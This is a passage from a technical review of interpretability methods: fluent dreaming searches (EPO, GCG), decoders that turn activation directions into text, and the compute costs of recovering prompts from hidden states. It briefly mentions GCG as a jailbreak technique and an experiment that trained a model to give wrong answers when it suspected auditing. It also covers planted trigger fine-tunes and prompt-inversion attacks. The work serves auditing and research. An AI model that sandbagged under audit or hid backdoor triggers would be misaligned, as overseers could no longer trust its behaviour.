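Researchers who study image models have long optimized images to activate a chosen neuron, a practice known as dreaming. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted it to text. A search that only maximizes activation tends to end in gibberish, so they subtract a penalty for improbable text:

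$$L_\lambda(x) = f(x) - \lambda H(x), \qquad H(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_i)$$

Here f(x) is the activation, and H(x) is the cross-entropy, the average surprise per token according to a language model. Perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to the power H. The weight λ sets the price of strange text. No single weight suits every direction, so their algorithm, evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), tries several at once:

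1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and choose eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to list the 512 most promising replacements at every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt and change one token in each copy to a listed replacement.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies. For each λ, keep the copy with the highest score.
5. Repeat for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt and rebuild the population from it, which helps the search leave dead ends.

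With one prompt and λ = 0, EPO becomes greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which other researchers devised to make models produce forbidden output. The table shows four prompts that one EPO run found for a neuron in layer 17 of Pythia-12B, an open model. A neuron is also a direction, along a single coordinate.

| Activation | Perplexity | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 30 | STV is the best format on TV, the radio and |
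| 2.10 | 49 | OPLE TODAY is the newest hit on TV, streaming online and |
| 3.03 | 94 | Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or |
| 3.54 | 3,596 | UCLA section, The CW incarnate ABC form currently 24 USA |

Twelve tokens of ordinary text have an average perplexity of about 40. The third prompt's perplexity of 121 is one standard deviation above that, so it is within the normal range, and the prompt reaches 84 per cent of the highest activation in the run. Requiring fluent text lowers the activation much more for some other targets. For a neuron in layer 2, the best prompt with a perplexity below 100 reached only 39 per cent of the highest activation.

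One run of EPO is not enough, because the result depends on the starting prompts. Thompson and colleagues ran it 60 times on a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example", and the highest activation found in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. The search stalls because it changes one token at a time. Replacing only one token of a two-token word can make the text worse, even if replacing both would improve it.

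They also tried 50 random directions at each of seven layers, and compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of text. With no limit on how unnatural the prompts could be, EPO's prompts aligned best with the directions. When they kept only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the scan did slightly better, so much of EPO's advantage on random directions came from unnatural text.

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on sparse autoencoder features in *ContextBench*. They divided each activation by the highest one in a sample of training text and counted only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Their detailed results cover 102 features of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

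| Source of the text | Mean activation (corpus maximum = 1) | Features where it beats the corpus examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 | 96 |
| GCG | 2.11 | 69 |
| GPT-4o, shown corpus examples and a description | 0.45 | 17 |
| Corpus examples | 0.85 | |

GCG produced sufficiently fluent text for only 80 of the features. Two variants of EPO in which another language model periodically rewrites the prompts averaged 3.6 and 3.8.

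The averages need some caution because the scale is probably wrong for a few features. One corpus example scores 35, though corpus examples should not exceed 1. The win rates avoid this problem because they compare texts on the same feature. The fluency limit is generous. A cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100, while Thompson and colleagues treat about 400 as the edge of ordinary text, although the two teams measured perplexity with different models. In a small check by Graham and colleagues, cross-entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings of fluency.

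A high score can also come from a shortcut. In a related task, the search edited a sentence in a story so that a given word became the likely continuation. The score was the difference between two tokens' logits, which is a projection of the last hidden state. In eight of 20 sampled stories, EPO inserted the wanted word itself. In a story about a healthcare plan, it made "rash" more likely by mentioning shingles, fever and headache, although the story called for the word's other meaning.

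A good direction can nevertheless make a search much easier. Graham and colleagues trained a model to give wrong answers whenever its prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. EPO never recovered this trigger when it maximized the probability of wrong answers. The team then trained a probe to detect the trigger. When EPO used the probe's direction as its target, the resulting prompts elicited wrong answers nearly 100 per cent of the time. The probe probably helped because a partly correct prompt already moves the projection, while the answers may not change until the trigger is complete. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an auditor usually doesn't have.

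### Giving a direction to a decoder

A decoder trained on hidden states is not trained on bare directions, which usually differ from hidden states in length. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives average hidden-state lengths of about 1,577 for a Qwen model, 772 for a Gemma model and 35 for a Llama model. Feature vectors are much shorter, and their length depends on convention. According to *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), every decoder vector has length 1 in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, while lengths in the similar Llama Scope range from 0.87 to 2.14.

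The content of a single direction is also unfamiliar to a decoder trained on full states. The sparse autoencoders in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* reconstruct each state of Qwen3.6-27B from about 64 features. A single feature lacks the other 63 and whatever all states have in common. The decoder has learned to interpret mixtures of features, and it may write almost anything when given a single feature.

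The simplest remedy is to scale the direction to the length of a typical state, though this does not supply the missing content. The typical length depends on the position. The Qwen model's states had an average length of 1,577 over the prompt but only about 840 over its replies.

An analyst can supply that content by adding the stretched direction to a neutral state, such as the average state, and comparing the decoded text with that of the neutral state alone. Too small an addition leaves the text unchanged, and too large a one makes the sum unfamiliar to the decoder again. The nearest published measurement uses no separate decoder. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* adds steering vectors, scaled to a multiple of the median state length, to the original model's states while the model writes from an empty prompt. A language model judge then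 reads eight of the texts and picks the vector's concept from ten candidates.

| Strength | Text concepts identified (%) | Persona traits identified (%) | Degenerate texts, persona vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 31 | 24 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 65 | 28 |
| 1 | 86 | 87 | 21 |
| 2 | 89 | 79 | 41 |

Degenerate texts are too short, repeat themselves or consist largely of symbols. A strength near the length of a real state works reasonably well for both kinds of vector, but a fifth of the persona texts are still unusable.

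The most thorough remedy is to train the decoder on directions, but a direction comes with no text to imitate. The same paper's decoder, a "maximally-activating example metamodel" (MAEM), works around this in two stages. It starts as a copy of Qwen3.6-27B and learns from eight million pairs of vectors and text. Half of the vectors are hidden states, paired with the text that produced them. The other half are encoder and decoder directions of sparse autoencoder features, paired with the corpus passages that activate the features most.

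The second stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no paired texts. The MAEM writes eight texts for each vector, and the frozen original model reads them. The reward is the highest cosine similarity between the vector and the states of the last 16 tokens, minus a small penalty for length. Training makes texts with above-average rewards more likely. Before the vector enters the MAEM, the system rescales it to match the state it is added to:

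$$r' = r + \lVert r \rVert\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here r is the MAEM's own state at a placeholder token after its second layer. The original length of v no longer matters.

The MAEM had never trained on steering vectors, so they test whether it works on new kinds of direction. The table shows how often the judge identified the concept from eight texts. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

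| Source of the texts | Text concepts (%) | Persona traits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8 | 83.7 |
| Natural-language autoencoder (writes descriptions) | 92.8 | 85.7 |
| Scan of 10 million tokens | 61.4 | 51.3 |
| Same model before training | 19.5 | 13.2 |
| Real texts with the concept | 99.4 | 99.2 |

The differences between the MAEM and the describing model are within the margin of error. Both did worse on other kinds of concept, with the MAEM scoring 70 per cent on programming concepts and 42 per cent on mathematical ones. The MAEM also conveys form poorly. For a vector representing structured lists, all 64 of its texts were lists, but the items were political, and the judge assessed the texts by their content.

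For sparse autoencoder features, the paper used 512 features from a dictionary that the MAEM hadn't trained on. The best of eight texts activated the feature 89 per cent of the time, and the best of 64 did so 94 per cent of the time. For the rarest quarter of features, the best of eight succeeded only 62 per cent of the time, compared with at least 97 per cent in the other quarters. The MAEM also failed on only 0.1 per cent of features that concern topics but on 29 per cent of those that concern lists and tables. One explanation in the paper is that a direction alone doesn't determine the context in which such a feature becomes active.

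The MAEM fails almost completely on random directions. Its texts reached an average cosine similarity of 0.05 with them, compared with 0.76 for hidden states of real texts. Each state has 5,120 entries, so the best of fifty tokens would reach about 0.03 by chance. The search results on random directions don't contradict this, because they are measured in standard deviations above random prompts, and in thousands of dimensions a cosine can be many standard deviations above average and still be small.

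These experiments can't show how much of the MAEM's success comes from reinforcement learning, because the paper has no comparison with a decoder trained using only the first stage and the same compute.

### Extreme, typical and varied inputs

Search is the better tool for finding the most extreme input. On the "for example" neuron, EPO found misspellings such as "exmaple" and compounds such as "example f.ie.", which an analyst would rarely see in a corpus. The MAEM usually stays closer to the corpus. With eight texts per feature, 31 per cent of the time it exceeded the highest activation in 10 million tokens. No published test compares the final MAEM with search on the same features. In an earlier run on different features, GCG reached higher cosines than a different version of the MAEM.

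The order reverses on hidden states. For 64 states of real texts, GCG and EPO reached average cosines of 0.39 and 0.40, while a single MAEM text reached 0.75. The searches were at a disadvantage because they optimized the plain cosine but were scored after an average state was subtracted. Still, the gap is large, and it makes sense that token-by-token changes can match a single feature more easily than a state with thousands of entries.

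Extreme inputs can mislead about what usually activates a direction. Above an activation of 5, the "for example" neuron responds almost only to such phrases, but many unrelated prompts produce activations up to that level. Someone who read only EPO's best prompts would conclude that the neuron has one meaning. Fluent text can also be untypical. The MAEM writes fluent text, but its reward favours strong alignment, so it too samples the top of the range. To find typical inputs, an analyst should scan a corpus and read passages from several levels of activation. Huang and colleagues sample around one observed activation, which answers a narrower question about that activation.

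Neither method easily produces a varied set of inputs. The paper measures variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct texts a set contains. Eight MAEM texts for a feature scored 2.2 on average, and eight corpus passages scored 2.9. For a feature that responds to the word "perpetuate", two of the MAEM's four strongest texts were about earthquakes, while the strongest corpus passages included one about harmful stereotypes and another about the conflict between religion and science. Repeated searches from different starting prompts give some variety because they stall at different texts, but nothing ensures that those texts are representative.

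### Testing whether a text reflects the direction

Re-encoding a text shows whether it activates the direction, but many texts score high, so a high score doesn't show that the direction represents the text's subject. To establish that, an analyst needs to rule out other explanations.

A text may score high on the target direction because it scores high on everything. In the toy example, the plaintiff's text has a projection of 4 on anger but 6 on the legal axis. A state with a large norm may have large projections on many directions, so the analyst should also score the text on other directions of the same kind and compare its score with those of ordinary texts. Thompson and colleagues use a weaker baseline of 1,024 strings of randomly chosen tokens, and express each result in standard deviations from the average of those strings. Another useful control is to swap the texts between directions.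 When the judge saw MAEM texts for a different steering vector, it never picked the right text concept, and 97 per cent of the time it picked the concept of the vector the texts came from.

The activation may also depend on a detail the reader overlooked. Thompson and colleagues replace each token in turn with 32 alternatives and record how far the activation falls. If a text seems to activate a direction because it is angry, calm versions of it should score low, and angry texts on other subjects should score high.

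The strictest test is whether the recovered texts help predict which new texts activate the feature. In the MAEM paper, a language model reads 16 texts for a feature, writes a description, and uses it to decide which of 40 unseen corpus passages activate the feature. Twenty of the passages do, and ten of the others come close to the threshold without passing it.

| Texts behind the description | Accuracy (%) | Activating passages accepted (%) | Other passages rejected (%) |
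|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus passages | 81 | 71 | 91 |
| MAEM texts | 68 | 38 | 99 |
| Corpus passages for a different feature | 50 | 7 | 94 |

Descriptions written from MAEM texts are specific but too narrow to cover most of the passages that activate the feature. Choosing the 16 most varied of the MAEM's 64 texts raised accuracy by only about one point. The test favours the corpus descriptions, because its passages resemble the ones those descriptions were written from. But it exposes a problem that re-encoding alone would have missed, since the MAEM's texts do activate most features.

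A steering vector needs a further test because it is meant to change the model's behaviour. A text with a high projection shows what activates the direction, but adding the direction may have a different effect. The analyst can add the vector, check whether the behaviour changes as the text suggests, and repeat the experiment with control vectors at the same strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* uses an unrelated feature and up to 50 random directions as controls.

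An analyst can also test a method on directions whose meaning she planted before relying on it. The MAEM paper does this with 48 small fine-tunes that make the model write a secret list of words after a trigger. Each fine-tune consists of a read vector, which detects the trigger, and a write vector, which the fine-tune adds to the state. Of the MAEM's texts for the write vectors, 85 per cent contained a word from the secret list when the trigger was a word such as "Norway", and 21 per cent did when it was a three-digit code. Of its texts for the read vectors, 69 per cent named the trigger when it was a word, and none did when it was a code.

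These figures are somewhat inflated because the paper reports whichever sign worked better. An analyst can't tell which way either vector should point, since reversing both leaves the fine-tune unchanged. Across both signs, only 35 per cent of the texts for the read vectors named the trigger word.

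## Counting the compute

Reported running times for activation inversion differ substantially between studies. SIPIT, the search that tries one token after another until one reproduces the target state, averaged 28 seconds for a 20-token prompt on GPT-2 small, or 1.4 seconds per token, when Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Słowikowski and Majewski ran the published code on ten-token prompts with an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, and measured 0.65 seconds per token. The 28-second average had a standard deviation of 36 seconds, so a few slow prompts probably account for much of the total.

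Counting how often a method runs the model removes most of these differences. The count is the same on any GPU and gives a common unit for comparing a search with a decoder, but it doesn't measure how long an analyst will wait.

### The token pass

The unit of compute is the token pass, which runs one token through the target model up to the layer the target comes from. If a search stores the attention vectors of the tokens it has already recovered, testing one candidate for the next position takes one token pass, however long the prefix is. Without this caching, each test in a 20-token prompt processes 10.5 tokens on average.

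When the weights stay fixed, a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass, because it computes gradients only for the activations. A gradient step on the input therefore takes two token passes per token. Training a network's weights takes about three, because the backward pass also computes a gradient for every weight.

The unit leaves out some smaller computations. For example, comparing one vector with all the token embeddings of Llama-3-8B takes about 7 per cent as much arithmetic as a pass through the whole model.

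### What a search costs

The table gives token passes per recovered token. The counts assume cached prefixes and, for SIPIT, one gradient step and one test per candidate. The last two rows are for a search that tests the whole vocabulary at each position.

| Search | Model | Gradient steps | Tests | Token passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPIT | Mistral-7B | 61 | 61 | 180 |
| SIPIT | Llama-3.1-8B | 270 | 270 | 810 |
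| Słowikowski and Majewski, fastest setting | GPT-2 small | Up to 600 | Up to 100 | Up to 1,300 |
| Słowikowski and Majewski, most accurate setting | GPT-2 small | Up to 2,000 | Up to 10,000 | Up to 14,000 |
| Qu and colleagues | Llama-65B | 2,000 | Up to 20 | 4,020 |
| Dong and colleagues, default | Llama-2-7B and others | 50,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Every token | Llama-2-7B | 0 | Up to 32,000 | Up to 32,000 |
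| Every token | Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | Up to 128,000 | Up to 128,000 |

On Llama-2, the default search of Dong and colleagues takes three times as much compute as testing the entire vocabulary at every position, which would recover the prompt exactly. Stopping at 20,000 steps, where the loss levelled off at the middle layer, would still take 40,000 passes. Gradient steps on the whole prompt do have the advantage of working on all positions at once.

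SIPIT took 112 seconds for ten tokens on Mistral-7B and 549 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B. Almost all of the difference comes from Llama's vocabulary, which is four times as large. SIPIT tried about 0.2 per cent of each model's vocabulary, and averaged 0.18 seconds per candidate on Mistral and 0.20 on Llama.

Trying tokens in random order took 3,890 seconds per 20-token prompt on GPT-2 small, about 140 times as long as SIPIT. A random order finds each token after about 25,000 tests on average, so each test took roughly 8 milliseconds. Running GPT-2 on one short input typically takes about that long, which suggests that the code tested candidates one at a time or in small batches.

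Słowikowski and Majewski timed their own search and SIPIT on the same 100 prompts. Their search took 17.8 seconds per token with a budget of 1,000 steps and 30.6 seconds with 2,000, which is 27 and 47 times as long as SIPIT. They write that most tokens need far fewer steps than the budget allows, but stopping early seems to save little time. In their larger runs, the average time per token was 14 to 16 milliseconds per budgeted step, whether the budget was 600, 1,000 or 2,000, and the median loss never fell to the stopping threshold. SIPIT therefore seems to gain most of its speed by testing a token after every step.

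Larger models take more compute per pass. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, inverting a 70-billion-parameter model took seven times as long and ten times as much memory as inverting a model about one-ninth its size. If the layers are split across several GPUs to provide that memory, most of the GPUs sit idle while one works, so GPU-hours can grow much faster than running time.

The search of Qu and colleagues also takes more compute when the attacker doesn't know the LoRA corrections in the earlier layers. They use five iterations in this case. If each iteration repeats the search for the prompt, the total compute is about five times the figure in the table.

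### What a decoder costs

A decoder's one-off compute goes to recording activations and training. Zhao and colleagues trained their adapter, which reads a single state, on 640,000 passages of 16 tokens, or about 10 million tokens. An A100 can probably process around 10,000 tokens a second through an 8-billion-parameter model in large batches, so recording the activations should take minutes. Training the adapter took about seven hours on two A100s, or 14 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning the generator as well took another 12 hours on the same hardware, for a total of 38 GPU-hours.

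By contrast, recording takes more compute than an epoch of training for the T5 inverter of Dong and colleagues, which reads every state of a prompt. Its training set contains two million instructions. If they average 26 tokens, like the test prompts, recording takes 52 million token passes through the first half of Llama-3.1-8B. T5-base has only about 220 million weights, compared with four billion in that half of Llama. At three passes per token, one epoch of training takes as much compute as about 9 million token passes through that half of Llama, a sixth of the compute for recording.

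Storing these states would take about 430 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. If the decoder trains for only one epoch, the builder can compute each state just before it is used and then discard it. Training for several epochs requires either storing the states or rerunning the target model each epoch.

Recording data for decoders that read the model's output over several steps takes more compute, because the model has to write a reply one token at a time. Nazir and colleagues used two million replies of 16 tokens, which required generating 32 million tokens, and generation uses a GPU less efficiently than reading finished text.

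A query then takes one generation pass. Drawing 64 samples and re-encoding each one multiplies the compute by more than 64. For a 16-token text, that is about 2,000 token passes, still less than a sixth of what SIPIT needs on Llama-3.1-8B.

### The break-even point

By the formula in the first section, a decoder and per-target search have used equal compute after N = C / (s − r) queries, where C is the decoder's one-off compute, s is the compute for one search and r is the compute for one decoding. C now includes recording as well as training. Suppose training takes 48 GPU-hours (172,800 seconds) and one decoding takes one second. SIPIT takes 549 seconds to recover ten tokens from Llama-3.1-8B, so N is 172,800 / 548, or about 315 queries.

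The table repeats this calculation for the published search times and for Zhao and colleagues' two training times. The calculation again assumes that each decoding takes one second, and also that a decoder for a smaller model takes as long to train as one for a larger model.

| Search with SIPIT | Seconds per prompt | 14 GPU-hours | 38 GPU-hours | 48 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10 tokens | 549 | 92 | 250 | 315 |
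| Mistral-7B, 10 tokens | 112 | 450 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| GPT-2 small, 20 tokens, A100 | 28 | 1,900 | 5,100 | 6,400 |
| GPT-2 small, 10 tokens, RTX A6000 | 6.5 | 9,200 | 25,000 | 31,000 |

The break-even point varies by a factor of 340 across the table, mostly because search times differ. Decoding time hardly matters on Llama, where raising it to ten seconds moves the break-even point from 315 to 321. On the RTX A6000, a decoder that took ten seconds would never break even, because the search takes less time than that.

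The adapter's training times are only a proxy, because the adapter reads a single state. Someone who had every state would train a decoder that uses them all, and the T5 inverter is a better guide to how much compute that would take.

Training the T5 inverter takes about 60 million token passes, including recording. The search by Dong and colleagues, with its default settings, takes 2.6 million passes for a 26-token prompt, so the decoder uses fewer passes overall after 23 prompts. SIPIT needs about 21,000 passes for that prompt, so the decoder uses fewer than SIPIT only after about 2,900 prompts. The figure of 23 is low mainly because the search by Dong and colleagues takes so many passes.

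### Batching

The break-even point between two methods can be very different in seconds than in token passes. Training the adapter sends each of the 640,000 passages, along with the adapter's 16 vectors, forward and backward through the 8-billion-parameter generator three times. That takes at least 123 million token passes, not counting the instructions that accompany each passage. SIPIT needs about 13,000 token passes for a 16-token prompt, so the decoder breaks even after about 9,500 prompts by this measure, compared with 57 prompts when measured in seconds.

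The gap comes from how fully each method uses the GPU. The training run completed at least 2,400 token passes per GPU-second, while SIPIT completed about 15 because it processed very few tokens at a time. SIPIT's running time on Llama therefore depends on its implementation at least as much as on the algorithm.

Batching could change which search is fastest. At 10,000 tokens a second, testing all 128,000 tokens of Llama's vocabulary would take 13 seconds per position, while SIPIT needed 55 seconds on average to find the right one. Stopping at the first match would cut the 13 seconds to about 6 on average. A ten-token prompt would then take about 64 seconds instead of 549, and a decoder that took 48 GPU-hours to train would break even after about 2,700 prompts instead of 315. These are estimates, and the real speed depends on how well the code shares the cached prefix among the candidates.

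An analyst who wants to use existing code should compare running times in seconds. Anyone about to write a search or pay for a large number of queries should also compare pass counts, which show how much faster the search could become.

### Layers, models and prompt lengths

The break-even point applies to a single decoder, which usually works for only one model and one layer. Training adapters like those of Zhao and colleagues for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 450 GPU-hours, and each layer would need its own 92 queries to break even. A single run of the target model can record activations from every layer, so the run doesn't have to be repeated for each one, but storage still grows with each layer. Training a separate adapter for each text length multiplies the compute again.

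The one-off compute also includes failed or exploratory runs, such as the four that Dong and colleagues needed to choose a limit on text length. Searches need one-off compute too if their settings need tuning. Trying each combination of three learning rates and two distance measures on five known prompts takes 30 searches before the first search for an unknown prompt.

Longer prompts favour the decoder. At 55 seconds per token, SIPIT would need about 15 hours for a 1,000-token prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, so a decoder that took 48 GPU-hours to train would save compute overall by the fourth prompt. The long-prompt inverter of Dong and colleagues needs even less compute. Recording its 9,485 training texts, cut to 256 tokens each, takes at most 2.4 million token passes, and ten epochs of training add the equivalent of about 4 million. One search over a 1,000-token prompt with the same team's default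 settings, at 100,000 passes per token, takes 100 million. By this count, training the decoder takes less than a tenth of the compute of a single search, although the search recovered more of the text on Llama-3-8B.

Length also changes how the searches compare. For 1,000 tokens, SIPIT needs about 810,000 token passes and the method of Qu and colleagues needs about 4 million. But SIPIT has to run its 270,000 tests one after another, while the other method takes 2,000 steps on the whole prompt and then tests one small batch per position, about 3,000 rounds in all. It could therefore finish far sooner despite doing five times the work, if the GPU is large enough to hold the prompt.

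### Accepting some errors

Recovering only about 90 per cent of the tokens doesn't always take less compute than recovering them all. Qu and colleagues recovered 88 per cent with about 4,000 passes per token. Testing every token in their 32,000-token vocabulary would take eight times as many passes and recover all the text if the states are exact. SIPIT is exact and needed only about 180 passes per token on Mistral-7B, which has a vocabulary of the same size, so accepting errors saves little compute if the states are clean enough for SIPIT.

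For decoders, by contrast, the last few points of accuracy take a lot of compute. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the generator, their total rose from 14 to 38 GPU-hours, but the share of recovered words rose by only about three percentage points.

An analyst who needs the exact text still has to search whenever the decoder is wrong. If the decoder recovers 61 per cent of prompts exactly, as the T5 inverter did on short instructions, and the analyst searches for the rest from scratch, the average saving per prompt falls from s − r to 0.61s − r. In the example with 48 GPU-hours, the break-even point rises from 315 prompts to about 510.

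### Single directions

When the target is a single direction, scanning a text collection is a competitive alternative to both methods. One run of EPO, the fluent search method by Thompson and colleagues, takes about 920,000 forward token passes, and computing the gradients adds a few per cent. Each starting point requires a separate run for each direction.

Scanning 10 million tokens takes as much compute as 11 such runs. The scan computes each state once and can then compare it with thousands of directions for almost no extra compute. With a dozen or more directions, it takes less compute than running even one search for each, so a trained decoder should be compared with the scan. Since both need little compute per additional direction, the decoder is worth using if it finds texts that the scan misses.

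## Starting a search from a decoder's guess

An analyst who has both a trained decoder and the model's weights doesn't have to choose between decoding and searching. There are four ways to combine them:

- Decode the activation, run the re-encoding check, and search only if the check fails.
- Use the decoded text as the starting point of the search.
- Let a learned model propose candidate tokens, and test them against the activation.
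- Train a second model to correct the decoded text, and apply it repeatedly.

Most published results concern proposals and correction, and many of them come from text embeddings instead of hidden states.

### What theory predicts

Variational autoencoders, a type of generative model, involve the same choice between search and a trained network. These models assume that a few hidden numbers lie behind each sentence, and training them requires estimating the likely values of those numbers. One can run a gradient search for each sentence or train an inference network that outputs an estimate in one pass. The network is faster, but its estimates are usually worse than the best available ones, a shortfall called the amortization gap.

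Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018) combined a trained network with per-target search in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*. The network makes a first estimate, and a fixed number of gradient steps then improves it. They also trained the network through those steps, so that it learned to make first estimates that lead to good final ones.

In one test, a small network with known weights generated five-token sequences from two hidden numbers, and each method had to estimate the numbers behind new sequences. The table gives an upper bound on the average surprise per sequence, so lower is better. In the last column, the methods also had to learn the generating network.

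| Method | Known generator | Learned generator |
|---|---|---|
| Inference network alone | 21.77 | 27.06 |
| Search alone, 20 steps | 22.33 | 25.82 |
| Network's estimate, then 20 steps | 20.13 | 25.21 |

The best possible score with the known generator is about 19.63. The combination came within 0.5 of it, while the network alone missed it by 2.1 and the search alone by 2.7. A search of more than 20 steps might have done better.

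Kim and colleagues argue that the extra steps are useful because even powerful networks fall short of the best estimate in practice, especially on complex data. In principle, a large enough network could learn it for every input, which would make the steps pointless. When the network and the steps were trained together without a cap on the size of the gradients, the network came to rely on the later steps and its own estimates became poor.

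*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) splits a network's error into two parts, and the same split works for inversion. Let D(x) be the distance between the activation of text x and the target, and let $\hat x$ be the decoder's text. Then

$$D(\hat x) = \underbrace{\min_x D(x)}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{D(\hat x) - \min_x D(x)}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

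If the target is an exact hidden state, the original text is at distance zero from it, so the approximation gap is zero and a good enough search could remove all of the decoder's error. If the target is a steered vector that no text produces, some error remains however good the search is.

The review *Amortized Variational Inference* (2022) points out that the refinement adds computation for every input. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) avoids this by having a second network adapt the first to each input, which keeps inference to a single pass. For inversion, a few extra passes matter less, because a search from scratch takes hundreds or thousands per token.

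Image researchers often use a simpler version, training the network first and adding the search afterwards. To invert a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator, an encoder predicts the input vector that would produce a given photograph, and gradient steps then refine the vector. *Flexible Neural Image Compression via Code Editing* (2022) describes the same two stages for compressing images. It warns that this approach can produce a worse generative model than joint training, because the model learns alongside an imperfect encoder. Recovering text from activations avoids this problem because the language model stays fixed.

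These precedents are encouraging, but they all refine continuous vectors, where any small step gives another valid candidate. Text changes by whole tokens, and a text with more correct tokens can produce activations further from the target.

### Searching only after a failed check

Let s be the cost of a search, r the cost of decoding and c the cost of checking, and let p be the share of prompts that the decoder recovers exactly. Decoding first costs r + c for every prompt, plus s for the share 1 − p that fail the check. This is cheaper than always searching if

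$$r + c + (1-p)\,s < s, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p\,s > r + c$$

Suppose decoding and checking a guess takes 1.1 seconds. SIPIT took 549 seconds to recover ten tokens from Llama-3.1-8B, so trying the decoder first saves time on average if its guess is right more than 0.2 per cent of the time. On GPT-2 small, where the search took 6.5 seconds, the guess must be right more than 17 per cent of the time. For large models, anyone who already has a decoder should therefore try it first. Whether to train one depends on the number of prompts.

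The check has to be strict enough to catch a wrong text. *PTP* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct a prompt from the language model's reply, working backwards from the prompt's last token. It suggests running the reconstructed prompt through the original model and checking whether it produces the same reply or one with the same meaning. This is a weaker test than comparing hidden states, because many prompts can lead to the same reply.

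Length causes more trouble. A decoder that gets each token right 99 per cent of the time recovers almost no 1,000-token prompts exactly, so decoding first saves only about two seconds, on average, of a 15-hour search. Discarding a text with ten wrong tokens is wasteful, though, and with a full state sequence there is no need to. One run of the model on the decoded text gives a state for every position, and the first mismatch marks the first wrong token. The analyst can then repair the text:

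1. Accept every token before the first mismatch.
2. Search for the right token at that position.
3. Put it in place, run the model on the rest of the decoded text, and return to step 1.

If a decoder's guess has ten errors spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, running the model takes about 6,000 token passes. The ten searches take about 8,100 more, at SIPIT's 810 per token on Llama-3.1-8B. The total is about 14,000, compared with 810,000 for searching every position. This estimate assumes the decoder's errors replace tokens without adding or dropping any.

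The procedure resembles speculative decoding, a standard way to speed up text generation. There, a small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one run and keeps those before the first mistake.

### The decoded text as a starting point

A search can start from the decoded text and edit it until the text's activation matches the target. This is the most direct way to combine the two methods, and it has the least evidence supporting it.

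In the toy model, a search that starts from the decoder's wrong text (c, b) can reach the right prompt (a, b) in one round. But a guess closer to the target is not always a better start. The search gets stuck at (b, a) but reaches the right prompt from (a, c) in one step, even though (b, a) is closer to the target. Starting from several of the decoder's samples is therefore safer than starting only from the closest one.

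A search that optimizes continuous vectors would start from the embeddings of the decoded tokens instead of the usual vectors. Qu and colleagues argue that optimization from a random starting point tends to end at vectors that reproduce the activation but lie far from the true embeddings. Starting near the true embeddings should make this less likely.

Słowikowski and Majewski compared starting points for the search and found that zeros and a random token's embedding both beat random noise. This supports starting from a decoder's guess only indirectly, because they didn't try a start near the right token. They also found positions where the optimized vector fitted the state well but still led to the wrong token, which they take as a sign of flat regions where the vector settles next to a neighbour of the right token. A correct guess would start the search on the right side of such a region,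 but a similar wrong guess might start it on the wrong side.

One wrong token in the decoder's guess can also cause the search to change correct tokens after it. Suppose the decoder gets only the fifth token of a prompt wrong. Every state from the fifth on differs from its target. If the search updates all positions together, the errors in the later states push the later vectors away from embeddings that were already right. To prevent this, the search can hold the first four positions fixed and fit the fifth vector to the fifth state before updating the rest. This is the repair procedure described above.

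### Proposals that the search tests

A learned model can also suggest tokens one position at a time, and the search tests each suggestion against the activation. Qu and colleagues call this semantic speculation. Their search tests ten next tokens suggested by Llama-7B along with the ten tokens nearest to the optimized vector.

The search uses suggestions from Llama-7B because, without them, it often missed punctuation and words such as "of", whose embeddings are easy to confuse with others. A language model can often guess these tokens from the text before them. Llama-7B acts only as a prior, since it reads only the tokens recovered so far and never sees the activation. It would therefore make the same suggestions for any target with the same beginning.

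Qu and colleagues set each list's length to 0, 10 or 20 tokens to see what each one contributes. Accuracy was low with only Llama's suggestions, higher with only the nearest tokens, and highest with both lists.

The lists work well together because they tend to contain the true token at different positions. The shares reported earlier for the default run imply that the true token was on both lists only 10.1 per cent of the time, half as often as if the lists were independent. Llama suggested the right token for two thirds of the positions that the nearest tokens missed, but for only one in seven of the rest.

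The search by Słowikowski and Majewski fails mostly on common function words and almost never on names, technical terms and digits, while trained decoders do worst on names, numbers and dates. The two methods therefore have complementary strengths, but a trained decoder may be a less natural partner for the search than a plain language model such as Llama, which can supply function words without any training on activations. However, a decoder can also propose content words when the search has no optimized vector to work from.

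The closest published example of a learned proposer that reads hidden states is Politis and Pappas's attack on GPT-2. Their linear map proposes candidates, and testing these raised token accuracy by roughly 30 points over the map alone. Qu and colleagues expect that testing tokens against the target would also improve decoders that work from output probabilities or written replies, but leave this to future work.

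If the search goes on to the rest of the vocabulary when every proposal fails, proposals change only its speed. Take an invented case based on SIPIT's average of 270 tries per token on Llama-3.1-8B. A decoder proposes ten tokens at each position. When the right token is among them, the search finds it in three tries on average. When it isn't, the search uses up the ten proposals and then needs its usual 270 tries, or 280 in total. If the proposals contain the right token 90 per cent of the time, the average is

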